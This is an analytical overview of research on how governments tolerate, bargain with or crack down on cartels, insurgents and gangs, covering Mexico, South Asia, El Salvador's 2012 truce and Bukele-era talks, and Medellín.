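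Even an honest policy of targeting the most violent cartel first can look corrupt, because it helps that cartel's rivals. When Calderón's predecessor, Vicente Fox, sent troops to the border city of Nuevo Laredo, rumours spread that he was doing a favour for the Sinaloa cartel. Calderón faced the same accusation. He had also won the presidency by only 0.58 percentage points, against an opponent who refused to accept the result, and could not risk appearing to side with a cartel. Treating all cartels alike gave him a defence against the accusation.

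Rio overcame both obstacles for a time. Allied politicians ran the city, state and federal governments, so the police forces were less likely to work against each other. Beltrame also changed the stated aim from ending the drug trade to taking territory away from men with "weapons of war". When journalists showed him footage of drug sales in a pacified favela, he answered that nobody in it appeared to be armed, and that this was worth far more than a few packets of cocaine. Few politicians are willing to say that. Governments that want the benefits of toleration without the blame have a strong incentive to hide the policy, but hiding it makes it harder for the groups to understand and easier for the next government to drop. *Making Peace in Drug Wars* also raises the possibility that some leaders don't realise a crackdown can provoke violence, or don't make reducing violence a priority.

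### When cartels fight each other

Attacks on the state are a small part of drug violence. Lessing's model leaves out killings between traffickers, which made up about 88% of Mexico's drug-related killings. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick 2020) models the fighting between cartels, with the government as an outsider whose policies affect what the cartels fight over and how long their leaders expect to survive.

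In the model, each cartel buys drugs, moves them along smuggling routes and sells them, while the government seizes some of the drugs. The cartels divide the routes by fighting. A cartel that accounts for 30% of all spending on fighting gets 30% of the routes. It therefore earns 30% of the combined drug profits, minus what it spent on fighting. Because the contest repeats in every period, cartels can agree to fight less and return to full-scale fighting as punishment if one of them breaks the agreement.

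Suppose two cartels share annual profits of 100. In the model, if their leaders care only about the present, each cartel spends 25 on fighting and keeps 25. If neither fought, each would keep 50. But either could then seize nearly all the routes with a small surprise attack, gaining about 50 that year but earning 25 instead of 50 in every later year, because the other cartel would fight back. Peace holds only if leaders value next year's money at two-thirds or more of this year's.

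A leader who expects to be dead or in prison next year cares less about next year's money. Suppose leaders who were certain to survive would value next year's money at 80% of this year's. With a 90% chance of survival, they value it at 72%, and peace holds. If the government starts hunting cartel leaders and their chance of survival falls to 50%, they value it at 40%, and peace collapses. The least violent agreement that can still hold then has each cartel spending 6.25 on fighting, which makes a surprise attack less tempting.

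Seizing drugs, by contrast, makes them scarcer and raises their price, and if buyers don't cut back much, the cartels' combined profits go up. Castillo and Kronick estimate that this happens as long as a 1% price rise reduces sales by less than about 1.1%, and many estimates for cocaine fall within that range. In the example, doubling the profits would not disturb a complete peace, because the temptation to break it and the punishment for doing so would both double. Under the partial agreement, each cartel's spending on fighting would double to 12.5. Castillo and Kronick suggest that this is why Mexican cartels had high profits and few killings before 2006. The hunt for their leaders then broke the peace, and after that every rise in profits fuelled the violence. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020) found that each 1% fall in the cocaine supply raised homicides by 0.12% to 0.16% in the Mexican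 municipalities most exposed to trafficking.

Making repression conditional does not automatically help. If the government threatens to seize more drugs from every cartel whenever violence rises, a cartel considering war knows that the seizures will raise drug prices and make the routes it captures more valuable. The threat therefore rewards starting a war. Hunting every cartel's leaders when violence rises makes breaking the peace more dangerous, but it also makes the other leaders too short-sighted to carry out a long punishment of the cartel that broke it.

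Punishing only the cartel that broke the peace avoids both problems. That cartel loses more of its shipments, so the routes it captured are worth less to it than to its rivals. With six cartels, the extra seizures could backfire only if a 10% price rise reduced sales by less than about 1.7%, and no estimate for cocaine is that low. Targeting only the offending cartel's leaders reduces violence in every version of the model.

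| Policy | Effect on fighting between cartels once complete peace has failed |
|---|---|
| More seizures from everyone | Rises |
| Hunting all leaders | Rises |
| More seizures from everyone when violence rises | Rises |
| Hunting all leaders when violence rises | Unclear |
| More seizures only from the cartel that broke the peace | Falls |
| Hunting only that cartel's leaders | Falls |

The results for seizures assume that buyers respond to price roughly as cocaine buyers do. Castillo and Kronick also hold the number of cartels fixed, which is a serious limitation for Mexico, where arrests split cartels into new ones.

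There is some evidence that governments can enforce peace between criminal groups. Trejo and Ley (2018), whom Castillo and Kronick cite, found that officials in Mexican states had policed agreements between cartels, and that cartels built private militias when a new party took the governorship and they lost the officials' protection. Officials have also helped uphold gang truces, as in El Salvador from 2012. Rio is a less certain example, because Castillo and Kronick suggest that Pacification worked by threatening only the gang leaders who broke the peace, but in Lessing's account the programme gave little priority to catching leaders and let several escape.

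Targeted punishment also requires the government to know who started the fighting. Mexican traffickers have a phrase, "calentar la plaza", for committing violence in a rival's territory so that the police will crack down on the rival. A government that promised to punish only the cartel that broke the peace would give every cartel a stronger reason to do this. Castillo and Kronick leave such attacks out of their model.

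## What datasets show about toleration and how it ends

Standard data on civil wars are a poor guide to toleration because they mostly record fighting. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts a conflict as active only in years with at least 25 battle deaths, so a government and a rebel group that keep a truce can drop off its list of active conflicts while both remain armed. Staniland (2017), in *Political violence in democracies (& America)*, recalls that he first hoped to code relations between governments and armed groups from existing data on wars, peace deals and ceasefires. He built a new dataset for his book *Ordering Violence*. It covers India, Pakistan, Burma/Myanmar and Sri Lanka over nearly seven decades, according to a summary by CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India.

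### How researchers code a relationship

The dataset classifies each group's relationship with the government as one of the four armed orders, from total war to alliance. It also records what the group wanted, such as independence, autonomy or control of the central government, and whether it opposed the state, supported it or belonged to a mainstream party. A group can move through several orders over time.

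Death counts alone would not identify the order. A year without killings might result from a live-and-let-live deal, or from containment that worked because the group feared punishment. Staniland's 2015 article on militias lists evidence that can separate such cases: where the government sends its forces, whom they attack or leave alone, whether it supplies the group, and what officials say in public and in private. Large operations against a group and its suspected supporters, together with hard-line statements, point to suppression. Containment is harder to identify because coders have to infer from the government's conduct how much violence it will accept, and a government short of soldiers may behave much like one that has chosen to hold back.

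### Ideology, size and tactical need

Governments in the region often crushed weak groups and tolerated stronger ones. Staniland attributes this pattern to how well a group's politics fit the government's own ideas about the nation, religion and the distribution of wealth. Governments tend to fight groups whose aims they consider incompatible with those ideas and cooperate with groups that share them. Groups in the grey zone between, which officials dislike but can live with, mostly face containment or get a limited bargain.

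The explanation would be circular if coders judged how threatening a group seemed from how hard the government fought it. Staniland avoids this by tracing each government's ideas to the movement that led the country to independence. The leaders of India's Congress party feared religious division most and were more flexible about language and tribe. Pakistan's rulers feared linguistic separatism and were more comfortable with Islamist groups. So India fought hard against Sikh and Kashmiri insurgents and bargained with the Nagas, while Pakistan went to war against Bengali separatists and made deals with Islamist militants. The two countries treated similar kinds of groups in opposite ways, which is good evidence for the explanation.

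Changes of government offer a second test of the theory. It predicts that all parties in India will tolerate tribal and linguistic groups, but that the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) will be harsher than Congress towards Muslim ones. Staniland (2020), in *Political Violence in South Asia*, reports that policy in the north-east and towards the Maoists stayed much the same after the BJP replaced Congress in 2014. But in Kashmir, the new government revoked the state's autonomy and carried out a massive crackdown. Both results fit the theory, although Kashmir had already been under heavy military control for decades.

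The claim that size matters less is harder to establish. Nobody has reliable figures for how many fighters a clandestine group had in 1965, and measurement errors usually make a factor's effect look smaller. Some groups in the data may also be strong because governments tolerated them, which gave them time to grow.

Staniland also allows for exceptions in which a government works with a group it would otherwise fight, because both want the same thing for a while. He expects this mainly during violent elections, international rivalries and intense civil wars. For example, Congress governments tolerated the Sikh preacher Jarnail Singh Bhindranwale to weaken the Akali Dal, a rival party in Punjab, according to *Friends or Foes?*, Open Magazine's review of the book. He soon became an enemy of the state. Pakistan's army likewise worked with some local warlords and splinter groups while fighting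 the Pakistani Taliban. These exceptions make the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because a case of a government cooperating with an ideological enemy may just be another tactical alliance.

The Open Magazine reviewer thinks Staniland gives too little weight to what governments can do. India and Myanmar both score high on containment, and both have difficult terrain and limited resources. The reviewer's main example is India's Maoist insurgency. The state quickly crushed its first phase, between 1967 and 1973, when it was mostly confined to West Bengal. Later Maoists withdrew into the forests of central India and survived there for decades, although governments of different parties pursued them. A Congress prime minister called them the country's greatest internal security threat, which suggests the government did not find them tolerable.

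Staniland answers that the United States, Europe and Japan have also been selective about which armed groups they fought, so weakness cannot be the whole explanation. The reviewer replies that rich countries may have had a choice where India did not. Later events in India partly support the reviewer. Spending by the home ministry, which runs the central police forces, rose by an average of 15% a year between 2011–12 and 2020–21, and in May 2025 Indian forces killed the Maoists' general secretary, Nambala Keshava Rao. If the government had merely been willing to live with the Maoists, it would have had less reason to keep hunting them as its forces grew.

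Staniland told The Diplomat that ideology is only one factor, and that a group's strength and foreign backing also matter. He accepts that the Maoists were easier to tolerate because they were far from places Delhi cared about. Foreign backing could explain part of the contrast between Kashmir and Nagaland, since Kashmir borders Pakistan, which has long supported militants there.

Like the bargaining models, the dataset mostly misses mixed motives within a government. Alex Thurston, who reviewed *Ordering Violence* in E-International Relations, doubts that any dataset could keep up with a country like Mali, which in 2020 alone had mass protests, a coup, fighting between jihadist groups and negotiations over a kidnapped politician. He also found the book's case studies thinly sourced. In *Excellent review of Ordering Violence by Alex Thurston*, Staniland (2024) conceded that the project had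 grown so large that he relied heavily on secondary accounts. On the page where he offers the data for download, *Pakistan Military Project*, he warns of "serious limitations".

### Collapse, incorporation and arrangements that continue

An armed order can change many times without ending the group. In his 2017 article, Staniland treats a relationship as over when the group collapses or the state incorporates it. He traces five Naga groups over six decades and looks more briefly at Karachi, the Indian state of Mizoram and the Wa areas of Myanmar. In Mizoram, a clear case of incorporation, the Mizo National Front rebelled in 1966, signed a peace accord in 1986 and entered state politics, and its leader became chief minister. The Tamil Tigers collapsed under military attack in 2009, three years after a ceasefire with the Sri Lankan government broke down.

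Many relationships have reached neither end. Staniland's 2020 survey of the region found that governments had crushed, demobilised or contained most revolts. He warned that a contained revolt can return, and two soon did. The Pakistani Taliban, which he had described as badly degraded, regained strength after the Afghan Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and in November 2022 it called off its latest ceasefire with Pakistan. In Myanmar, the coup of February 2021 escalated the conflicts with ethnic insurgents, who then had even less reason to trust the army.

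Arrangements that are still running also make it hard to say how long toleration usually lasts. Suppose one deal ended after two years, another ended after four, and a third is still in force after twenty. Averaging only the finished deals gives three years and ignores the longest-lasting one. Counting the third deal as ending at twenty years would also be wrong, since it may last much longer. Researchers can instead record it as having lasted at least twenty years, but they need accurate starting dates, which tacit pacts rarely have.

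### Ceasefires in civil wars

Declared ceasefires are easier to date. The largest collection, described in *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022), contains 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts and 66 countries between 1989 and 2020. It includes verbal and written arrangements, and ceasefires that only one side declared. In any given year, about a third of ongoing civil conflicts have at least one ceasefire, according to *Understanding Ceasefires*.

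The total comes to about 20 ceasefires per conflict. This suggests that many were brief, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because a government facing several rebel groups may sign a separate truce with each, and a truce for a religious holiday is meant to end when the holiday does. Most of these ceasefires were probably pauses in a war that both sides still hoped to win, so they are weak evidence about governments that have come to tolerate an armed group.

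ETH Zurich's *Why conflict parties cease fighting* reports that ceasefires are common in the first month of a conflict, and that it then takes an average of four years for the chances to rise again. The later rise fits the bargaining models better than the early cluster does, because the two sides learn about each other's strength as they fight. Ceasefires are also more likely in particularly bloody months. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022), in *Costs and Cover*, argue that leaders accept the drawbacks of a truce when the fighting is doing more damage, and that mediation can give them political cover.

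It is hard to measure whether ceasefires work, because the sides tend to agree to them when and where the fighting is worst. An unusually bloody month would often be followed by a calmer one even without a truce, so comparing violence before and after a ceasefire will exaggerate its benefit. Comparing conflicts with and without ceasefires could make ceasefires look useless, because the conflicts that have them tend to be more violent to begin with.

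In *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, Clayton and Sticher compared written ceasefires from 1990 to 2019. They argue that whether a ceasefire stops the violence depends on its provisions and on the bargaining problem the sides were trying to solve. A short text may be enough for two sides that want a few days to remove the wounded, but it would be a weak basis for leaving a rebel army in place for a generation.

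Waterman (2021), in *Ceasefires and State Order-Making in Naga Northeast India*, calls the 1997 Naga ceasefire one of the world's longest truces and describes it as alternating between coexistence and limited conflict. Its rules are ambiguous, and so is their application outside the state of Nagaland. This ambiguity may have helped the ceasefire survive, since neither side had to give up its claims in writing, but it also left room for repeated disputes.

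*Naga Militancy and Violent Politics in the Shadow of Ceasefire* found that the truce contained the fighting between the rebels and Indian forces, but violence between rival Naga factions and other armed groups continued unabated. Deaths across the north-east eventually fell, from about 1,100 in 2008 to fewer than 100 in 2018. The steep part of the decline began more than a decade after the truce, so the truce alone can't explain it. Staniland also credits larger security forces, deals with other insurgent groups, and better cooperation from Bangladesh and Myanmar.

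### Hidden pacts and deals that never formed

Coders depend heavily on press reports, official statements and histories, which record open fighting better than quiet understandings. Even death counts are uncertain. Staniland notes that official Indian figures probably undercount civilians, and that both media and government reports are unreliable about which of the dead were militants. He trusts the data only for broad trends. Tacit pacts are even harder to find, because often the only visible sign is a lack of fighting.

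Secret pacts could make toleration look less stable than it is. Suppose governments make 20, and half of them collapse. If reporters find out about all ten that collapsed but only five that lasted, the known failure rate is 67%, when the true rate is 50%. Secrecy may also make toleration look more stable than it is, because a pact that ends quietly after a few months could go unrecorded.

The data also leave out pacts that never formed. If another 30 governments sought a pact and could not get one, only ten of 50 attempts produced a lasting pact. A government deciding whether to try would want to know that 20% success rate, but researchers can usually count only the pacts that formed. The groups that agreed to restraint were probably the ones most willing to keep it, so the others would probably have broken a pact more often.

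### Gang rule alongside the state

Surveys can find arrangements that neither the government nor the gang has declared, because the people who live under them know who is in charge. *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2020 round of Latinobarómetro, an opinion survey of 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 countries. Interviewers asked respondents whether there were gangs, drug groups or other armed groups where they lived, and read those who said yes a list of things such groups might do. Uribe and colleagues counted people as living with criminal governance if they said that the groups imposed order, improved security or controlled robberies, but not if they reported only extortion or violence.

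| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Respondents reporting criminal governance | 14% |
| Range between countries | 5% to 26% |
| People living with it, using the survey as sampled | 77–101 million |
| People living with it, after reweighting to match the population better | 67–90 million |

Even the lowest of these estimates is about one in nine Latin Americans. Some respondents may have taken "where you live" to mean their whole municipality rather than their neighbourhood, and reported a gang on the other side of town. A Colombian survey that also asked whether people were personally subject to gang rules found lower rates. But Uribe and colleagues think more cases were missed than wrongly counted, because interviewers have trouble entering areas under tight gang control and residents may be reluctant to tell a stranger that a gang keeps them safe.

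The figures are also getting old. Igarapé Institute's *From Narco Cartels to Criminal Networks* (2026) still uses the 14% estimate, or roughly 80 million people, but the interviews behind that estimate took place before El Salvador began mass arrests of gang members in 2022.

Gangs can rule an area without having made a deal with the government. Uribe and colleagues describe places where officials collude with gangs, places where gangs govern to keep the police away, and places where the two sides have come to depend on each other without intending it. In all of these places, the state leaves the gang in existence. An article in LASA Forum notes that police and soldiers can typically enter gang-ruled areas at will, sometimes with violence, but rarely stay for long.

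Among survey respondents who reported criminal groups nearby, those in areas with more police stations, schools, hospitals and other public institutions were more likely to say that the groups provided order. So were those who thought the state governed well. These findings contradict the common idea that gangs govern where the state is absent. Economic development might encourage both state and gang government, or the state might build more institutions where gangs are strong. Gangs might also start keeping order because the state is nearby, for example to stop robberies that would bring in the police. The survey cannot separate these explanations. If the last is right, a larger police presence could give a gang more reason to restrain its members and still leave it in control of the neighbourhood.

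## Statistical studies of the Salvadoran gang truce of 2012–2014

Deals between governments and gangs usually leave few records. The truce that El Salvador's two main gangs began in March 2012 is an exception, because a news website exposed it within days and the police recorded monthly homicides in every municipality. Researchers have used those counts to estimate how many lives the truce saved and how many people died after it collapsed.

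### What the two sides exchanged

MS-13 and Barrio 18 grew out of gangs that deportees and returning migrants brought from the United States in the 1990s. The two gangs made much of their money by extorting shops and bus drivers. By 2011 El Salvador had about 70 homicides a year per 100,000 people, and President Mauricio Funes appointed a retired general, David Munguía Payés, as security minister. Munguía Payés promised to cut homicides by at least 30%, and most people expected a crackdown. According to *The Politics of Violence Reduction* (van der Borgh and Savenije, 2019), he secretly let two mediators, a former guerrilla commander and a Catholic bishop, negotiate with gang leaders in a high-security prison.

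The government moved about 30 leaders to ordinary prisons, where they had more visitors and could communicate with members outside. It also agreed to take soldiers out of the prisons. In return, the leaders promised to reduce violence and stop attacks on the police and army. Killings fell from almost 14 a day to about five. The two sides apparently put nothing in writing, and rumours persist that the government also paid the leaders.

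The transfers rewarded the leaders and also let them keep their side of the deal. Raúl Mijango, one of the mediators, said a gang decision needed the agreement of about 90 people, which leaders in isolation could hardly obtain. The government therefore had to strengthen the gangs' leadership to reduce killings.

Official support ended after little more than a year. In May 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that a general could not run public security, so Munguía Payés lost his post. His successor stopped the leaders' meetings and the mediators' prison visits, and the public prosecutor later arrested gang representatives who had helped run the truce. The president who took office in June 2014 rejected the truce altogether.

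| Year | Recorded homicides | State of the truce |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4,371 | Not yet begun |
| 2012 | 2,576 | In force from March |
| 2013 | 2,492 | Government withdraws support from May |
| 2014 | 3,912 | Breaking down |
| 2015 | 6,657 | Government revokes the last concessions in February |

### The estimate of 5,500 lives saved

The best-known evaluation, *Gang truce for violence prevention, El Salvador* (Katz, Hedberg and Amaya, 2016), compared homicides in all 262 municipalities in the 26 months before the truce and the 22 months after it began. It estimated the existing trend and seasonal pattern, then tested whether the homicide rate shifted when the truce started, allowing for killings in earlier months and in neighbouring municipalities.

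The homicide rate was 39% lower during the truce than the model would have predicted without it (95% confidence interval: 31% to 46%). When Katz and colleagues added controls such as income, unemployment, schooling and the number of gang members, the estimated reduction grew to 45%.

The figure of 5,500 lives saved is less certain than these percentages. Killings fell from an average of about 354 a month to 218, which comes to about 3,000 fewer deaths over 22 months. The other 2,500 come from a forecast in which Katz and colleagues extended the rising trend of the previous two years. Homicides had been rising for a decade, so some further increase was plausible, but nobody can know whether they would have kept rising at the same pace.

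The truce also began everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected part of the country to compare against. The model's estimate of the truce's effect would include the effect of anything else that changed in March 2012. This is a fairly minor worry here, because killings fell by more than half within days of the prison transfers, and economic or demographic changes don't work that fast.

The truce also reduced homicides more in municipalities with more imprisoned MS-13 members. The reduction was about 38% in municipalities with ten such prisoners per 100,000 residents and about 70% in those with 400. Katz and colleagues took this as a sign that MS-13's prisoners could control members on the street. For Barrio 18, the effect was slightly weaker where there were more prisoners, but this difference could have been due to chance. Barrio 18 had split into two hostile factions, so its imprisoned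 leaders may have had less authority to enforce a truce.

### Counting the deaths after the collapse

Early judgements of the truce were often favourable. In *Mediating criminal violence*, Whitfield called it a considerable achievement, though fragile and imperfectly managed. Katz and colleagues also used data only up to the end of 2013, before the worst of the violence returned, but they warned that the truce's long-term harm might outweigh its benefit.

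In *Killing as Capital*, Jones and Lloyd (2025) followed homicides until the end of 2016. They used a difference-in-differences model, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. They estimate that the truce prevented 1,130 homicides while it was in force and another 551 while the government gradually withdrew its concessions. They also estimate that there were 2,250 additional homicides after the government completely revoked the truce. On these figures, the truce led to a net loss of 569 lives.

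That total is a small difference between two larger estimates, so a moderate error in either could reverse its sign. It is also hard to find a comparison group for a national truce. The model would underestimate the lives saved if the truce also reduced killings in the comparison group, and the lives lost if the later violence spread there.

Any estimate of how many lives the truce saved depends on how many homicides would have occurred without it. If homicides had stayed at their 2011 level, El Salvador would have had 17,484 between 2012 and 2015. It recorded 15,637, about 1,850 fewer, even with the surge of 2015. Jones and Lloyd also count 2016, when killings were still above the 2011 level. The estimate would be higher under a rising forecast, like the one Katz and colleagues used, and lower under a falling one. The evidence that the truce reduced killings while it lasted is strong, but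 whether it saved lives overall remains uncertain.

### Hidden bodies

Some critics say the gangs hid more bodies rather than killing fewer people. The political scientists José Miguel Cruz and Angélica Durán-Martínez (cited by van der Borgh and Savenije) argue that when a government rewards gangs for a lower homicide count, it gives them a reason to hide murders. Two Barrio 18 members told one of the two researchers that the gang made people who broke the truce "disappear". Searchers later found mass graves, and the number of missing people in police records rose from 545 in 2012 to 1,070 in 2013.

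Katz and colleagues found no significant increase in disappearances during the truce, and an apparent decrease after they adjusted for the earlier trend. But they had only yearly counts, which are too few to establish a trend, and averaging 2012 and 2013 hides the fact that disappearances doubled between those years. They also found that police homicide figures matched those of the national forensic institute almost perfectly, which suggests reliable record-keeping, but neither body can count victims who have not been found.

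Even so, hidden murders are unlikely to explain most of the decline. If all 1,070 people reported missing in 2013 had been murdered and none was already in the homicide figures, that year's total would have been 3,562. This is still 19% below the recorded figure for 2011, which excludes any murders hidden that year. To cancel the whole decline, the gangs would have needed to hide about 1,900 more bodies in 2013 than in 2011. Murders almost certainly fell, but probably by less than the official figures show, because families who feared the gangs may not have reported every disappearance.

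### Extortion

The gang leaders had promised to reduce killings but not to end extortion. Police recorded 22% fewer extortion cases per month after the truce began, but Katz and colleagues found no change once they allowed for the earlier trend. Bus companies and other businesses said the gangs were demanding more money than before. One large transport union estimated that its members paid about $36 million in 2013.

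Police records are a poor measure of extortion because shopkeepers who fear the gang have little reason to report it. Businesses that wanted the government to end the truce also had a motive to exaggerate it. It is therefore unclear whether extortion increased, but nothing suggests that it fell substantially, even though people in gang areas were less likely to be murdered.

### Killing as a bargaining tool

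Jones and Lloyd think the surge of 2015 and 2016 was partly a negotiating tactic. Once the government had offered better prison conditions in return for fewer killings, gang leaders knew they could trade a reduction for concessions, and they could kill more people to push the government into a new deal. Their main evidence, according to El Salvador Now's analysis of the study, *Did El Salvador’s Gang Truce Lead to More Violence?* (2025), is that homicides rose more in municipalities where one gang was dominant than in those that rival gangs were contesting. A renewed war between the gangs would have produced the opposite pattern. Officials from both main political parties had also met gang leaders to discuss further concessions, so the gangs had reason to expect another deal.

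This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show whom the gangs were killing or why. Jones told InSight Crime that the data contain little about the victims. The police were also fighting the gangs at the time and killed some suspected members illegally. A dominant gang might have clashed more with the police than one busy fighting a rival, which would produce the same pattern without any plan to force negotiations. In March 2016 the gangs agreed to respect each other's territory, and homicides fell by nearly half, so rivalry must have caused much of the killing.

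The surge also followed the government's decision to break the deal, which makes it hard to say what the truce itself caused. Leaders who had lost their privileges no longer had a reason to restrain their members, and the truce may have left them with more control over those members. A government that kept its promises might have avoided the surge. But Funes could not bind his successor, and the truce was so unpopular that all the main presidential candidates had turned against it by mid-2013. Anyone considering such a deal has to take into account the likely violence after its collapse. The gangs went on talking to politicians in secret until the mass arrests of 2022.

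### Why gang leaders could deliver in El Salvador and Medellín

Cruz and Durán-Martínez compared the Salvadoran truce with a deal in Medellín, Colombia. They argue that such pacts reduce recorded killings when the state is united enough to deliver what it offers and the group's leaders can control their members. The same conditions allow leaders to order members to hide any remaining murders.

Medellín had many local truces in the 1990s, but each covered only a few gangs. By 2003 a paramilitary commander, Diego Fernando Murillo, had brought most of the gangs under his control. The national government offered him and his men lenient treatment if they demobilised, and the city supported the plan. The homicide rate fell by 81% between 2002 and 2007. However, disappearances rose, and killers used knives and blunt objects more often, perhaps to make murders look unconnected to organised crime.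 The government extradited Murillo to the United States in 2008 after evidence mounted that he was still running criminal businesses. Two of his heirs then fought to replace him, and the homicide rate doubled.

The pact in El Salvador failed when the state stopped supporting it, and Medellín's failed when the group lost its leader. Two cases cannot prove a general rule, and army operations and investment in poor districts probably also reduced violence in Medellín. Still, the comparison fits the finding by Katz and colleagues that the Salvadoran truce worked best where MS-13 had many members in prison.

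Medellín's crime bosses later made a similar agreement. According to Modern War Institute's *The Terrible Trade-Off*, an essay by three researchers who have interviewed many of them, about 17 mafia-like organisations formed a council in 2012 to settle disputes. The government helped, perhaps unintentionally, by holding their leaders in the same prison blocks. When homicides began to rise in 2019, leaders from several prisons were put in one holding cell for a few days, together with a trusted intermediary. Within a month, homicides had fallen to their earlier level. *The Terrible Trade-Off* argues that this kind of peace strengthens gangs, because groups that can agree not to fight can also agree to keep drug prices high.

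### Truces in other countries

Truces elsewhere have mostly done worse. In Trinidad and Tobago, a study by Edward Maguire found that killings fell briefly and then rose. The truce covered only part of the country, and gangs outside it attacked members who had joined. A partial truce in Jamaica had no significant effect on homicides in the area it covered, but homicides rose in other areas, possibly because gangs used the calm to regroup and attack rivals there. Katz and colleagues report that after the Crips and the Bloods made peace in south-central Los Angeles in 1992, homicides fell by 35% in three months and then doubled over the next eight months.

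They also name Belize, Guatemala and Honduras as countries that tried to copy El Salvador's apparent success. But Belize's truce began in 2011, before El Salvador's, when the government gave gang members paid work, and it broke down after the money ran short. In Honduras, imprisoned leaders of MS-13 and Barrio 18 announced a truce in 2013, but killings did not fall as they had in El Salvador. These cases are consistent with the view that a truce needs leaders who control most of the violence and a government that keeps paying for restraint.

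### How Medellín's gangs respond to the state

A gang may also restrain itself without any deal. Almost every poor or middle-income neighbourhood in Medellín has a small drug-selling gang, called a combo, and many combos settle disputes and punish thieves. The Latin American survey by Uribe and colleagues found more of this kind of gang rule where the state was stronger, but could not show which caused the other. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) used a better test, based on Medellín's 1987 redrawing of its districts. The change left some blocks farther from their police station and city offices than similar blocks just across the new boundary. Over the next three decades, the number of police per resident almost tripled, and the closer blocks were better placed to benefit.

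In 2019 Blattman and colleagues surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. Residents reported 23% more gang rule on blocks that the new boundaries had left 400 metres closer to the state's offices. The increase seemed to come mainly from neighbourhoods near profitable drug markets. Gang leaders said that keeping order gave the police less reason to visit, and that they particularly avoided homicides because these brought in specialised outside units, which were hard to bribe or frighten. This resembles conditional repression, although nobody had to negotiate it. The leaders also believed that keeping order made residents loyal to them, but the survey did not support this.

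El Salvador's gangs had much less drug income to protect. Blattman and colleagues note that the country has virtually no retail drug trade, and suggest that its gangs could therefore be more abusive. If so, police attention hurt them less than it hurt a combo, and the government had to offer something else, such as better prison conditions, to make restraint worthwhile.

Replacing the services that gangs provide has proved difficult. *State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with Medellín's government in 80 small areas with local gangs. The city greatly increased its civilian services for 20 months in 40 of these areas, chosen at random. J-PAL's *Contesting Criminal Gang Governance in Medellin* reports that these 40 areas had one city liaison for every 2,000 people, compared with one for every 120,000 elsewhere. On average, residents barely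 noticed the increase. Where the state had been relatively strong at the start, its legitimacy rose by about 10%, and reported crimes and emergency calls about fights and disorder fell by 40%. Where it had been weak, officials often failed to deliver what they had promised, and nothing improved.

The gangs did not provide fewer services, even in the areas where the programme worked best. However, the experiment added no police, and gang members told the researchers that the police were their main concern.

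## Testimony and indictments on El Salvador's secret gang talks and the 2022 crackdown

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in June 2019, five years after his predecessor rejected the gang truce. Homicides fell steeply during his first years in office, and he credited a policing programme called the Territorial Control Plan. Salvadoran journalists and US officials say his government had also made a secret deal with MS-13 and Barrio 18, which Bukele denies. In March 2022 the gangs killed more than 80 people in a weekend, and the government responded with mass arrests that ended the gangs' control of most of the country.

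### The evidence that talks took place

El Faro, a Salvadoran investigative news website, published the first detailed account of the talks in September 2020. It had obtained prison logbooks and intelligence reports describing visits to jailed MS-13 leaders by Osiris Luna, the director of prisons, and Carlos Marroquín, the head of a government social programme. Prison staff wrote these records at the time and had no obvious reason to invent the visits, so they are good evidence that the meetings happened. They are weaker evidence of what the participants agreed to, because the staff may have been repeating what prisoners told them.

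An anti-mafia unit in the attorney general's office was also investigating. Its former head, Germán Arriaza, told Reuters in 2021 that the unit had documents and photographs showing a deal with both gangs. After Bukele's party won a two-thirds majority in the Legislative Assembly, the new Assembly dismissed the attorney general on its first day in session, in May 2021, and his successor broke up the unit. The unit's files may be the best evidence, since state investigators collected them to use in court, but no judge has examined them.

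In December 2021 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Luna and Marroquín for negotiating with the gangs on the government's behalf. The Treasury doesn't have to prove its case in court before imposing sanctions, and it published its conclusions without the intelligence behind them. The sanctions are therefore evidence of what American officials believed at a time when their relations with Bukele were poor.

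Federal prosecutors in New York gave more detail in an indictment of 13 MS-13 leaders, unsealed in February 2023. A grand jury had found probable cause for the charges, but grand juries hear only the prosecution's side. A trial would test the claims about the talks, but one chance for that was lost in 2025, when the Justice Department, citing foreign policy, dropped its charges against César López Larios, a leader indicted in a related case, and sent him back to El Salvador. Associated Press' *A mass trial of alleged MS-13 gang members wraps up* (2026) names him among the men on trial there.

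In May 2025, El Faro published video interviews in which two leaders of a Barrio 18 faction gave first-hand accounts of dealings with Bukele's circle. They said these went back to his campaign for mayor of San Salvador, years before he became president. Both men had fallen out with the government and had reason to embarrass it, and neither had documents to prove the earliest claims. But they belonged to a different gang from the MS-13 leaders in the prison records, and their account of meetings with Marroquín matched the earlier evidence.

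Bukele has called the allegations lies. In 2020 he answered El Faro with photographs of gang prisoners stripped to their underwear and packed together on a prison floor, and asked whether these were the privileges he was supposed to have granted. The pictures were from that April, when the government punished a burst of killings by locking rival gangs in the same cells. They show that the government could be harsh, but it would also have reason to punish killings harshly if it were enforcing a deal. The people making the claims have also come under pressure. Bukele announced a money-laundering investigation of El Faro within weeks of its first report, and in April 2022 the Assembly made it a crime to spread gang messages, with prison terms of up to 15 years.

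The release of Élmer Canales, an MS-13 leader known as Crook, is the fact hardest to reconcile with the denials. He was serving a long sentence in El Salvador and the United States had asked for his extradition, yet he left prison in November 2021. Mexican police caught him two years later and sent him to the United States. His capture abroad proves that he was out of prison, even if the witnesses are unreliable. American prosecutors wrote in a court filing that Salvadoran officials had driven him to the Guatemalan border.

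This evidence makes it very likely that officials negotiated with the gangs. The terms are less certain because no signed agreement has appeared.

### What each side is said to have offered

| Alleged term | Who alleges it |
|---|---|
| The gangs would kill fewer people | El Faro, the Treasury and US prosecutors |
| The gangs would support Bukele's party in the 2021 elections | El Faro and the Treasury |
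| Jailed leaders would get better conditions | El Faro, the Treasury and US prosecutors |
| The gangs would receive money | The Treasury; US prosecutors describe it as a demand |
| The government would soften anti-gang laws | El Faro describes it as a promise, US prosecutors as a demand |
| The government would refuse to extradite leaders to the United States | US prosecutors describe it as a demand |

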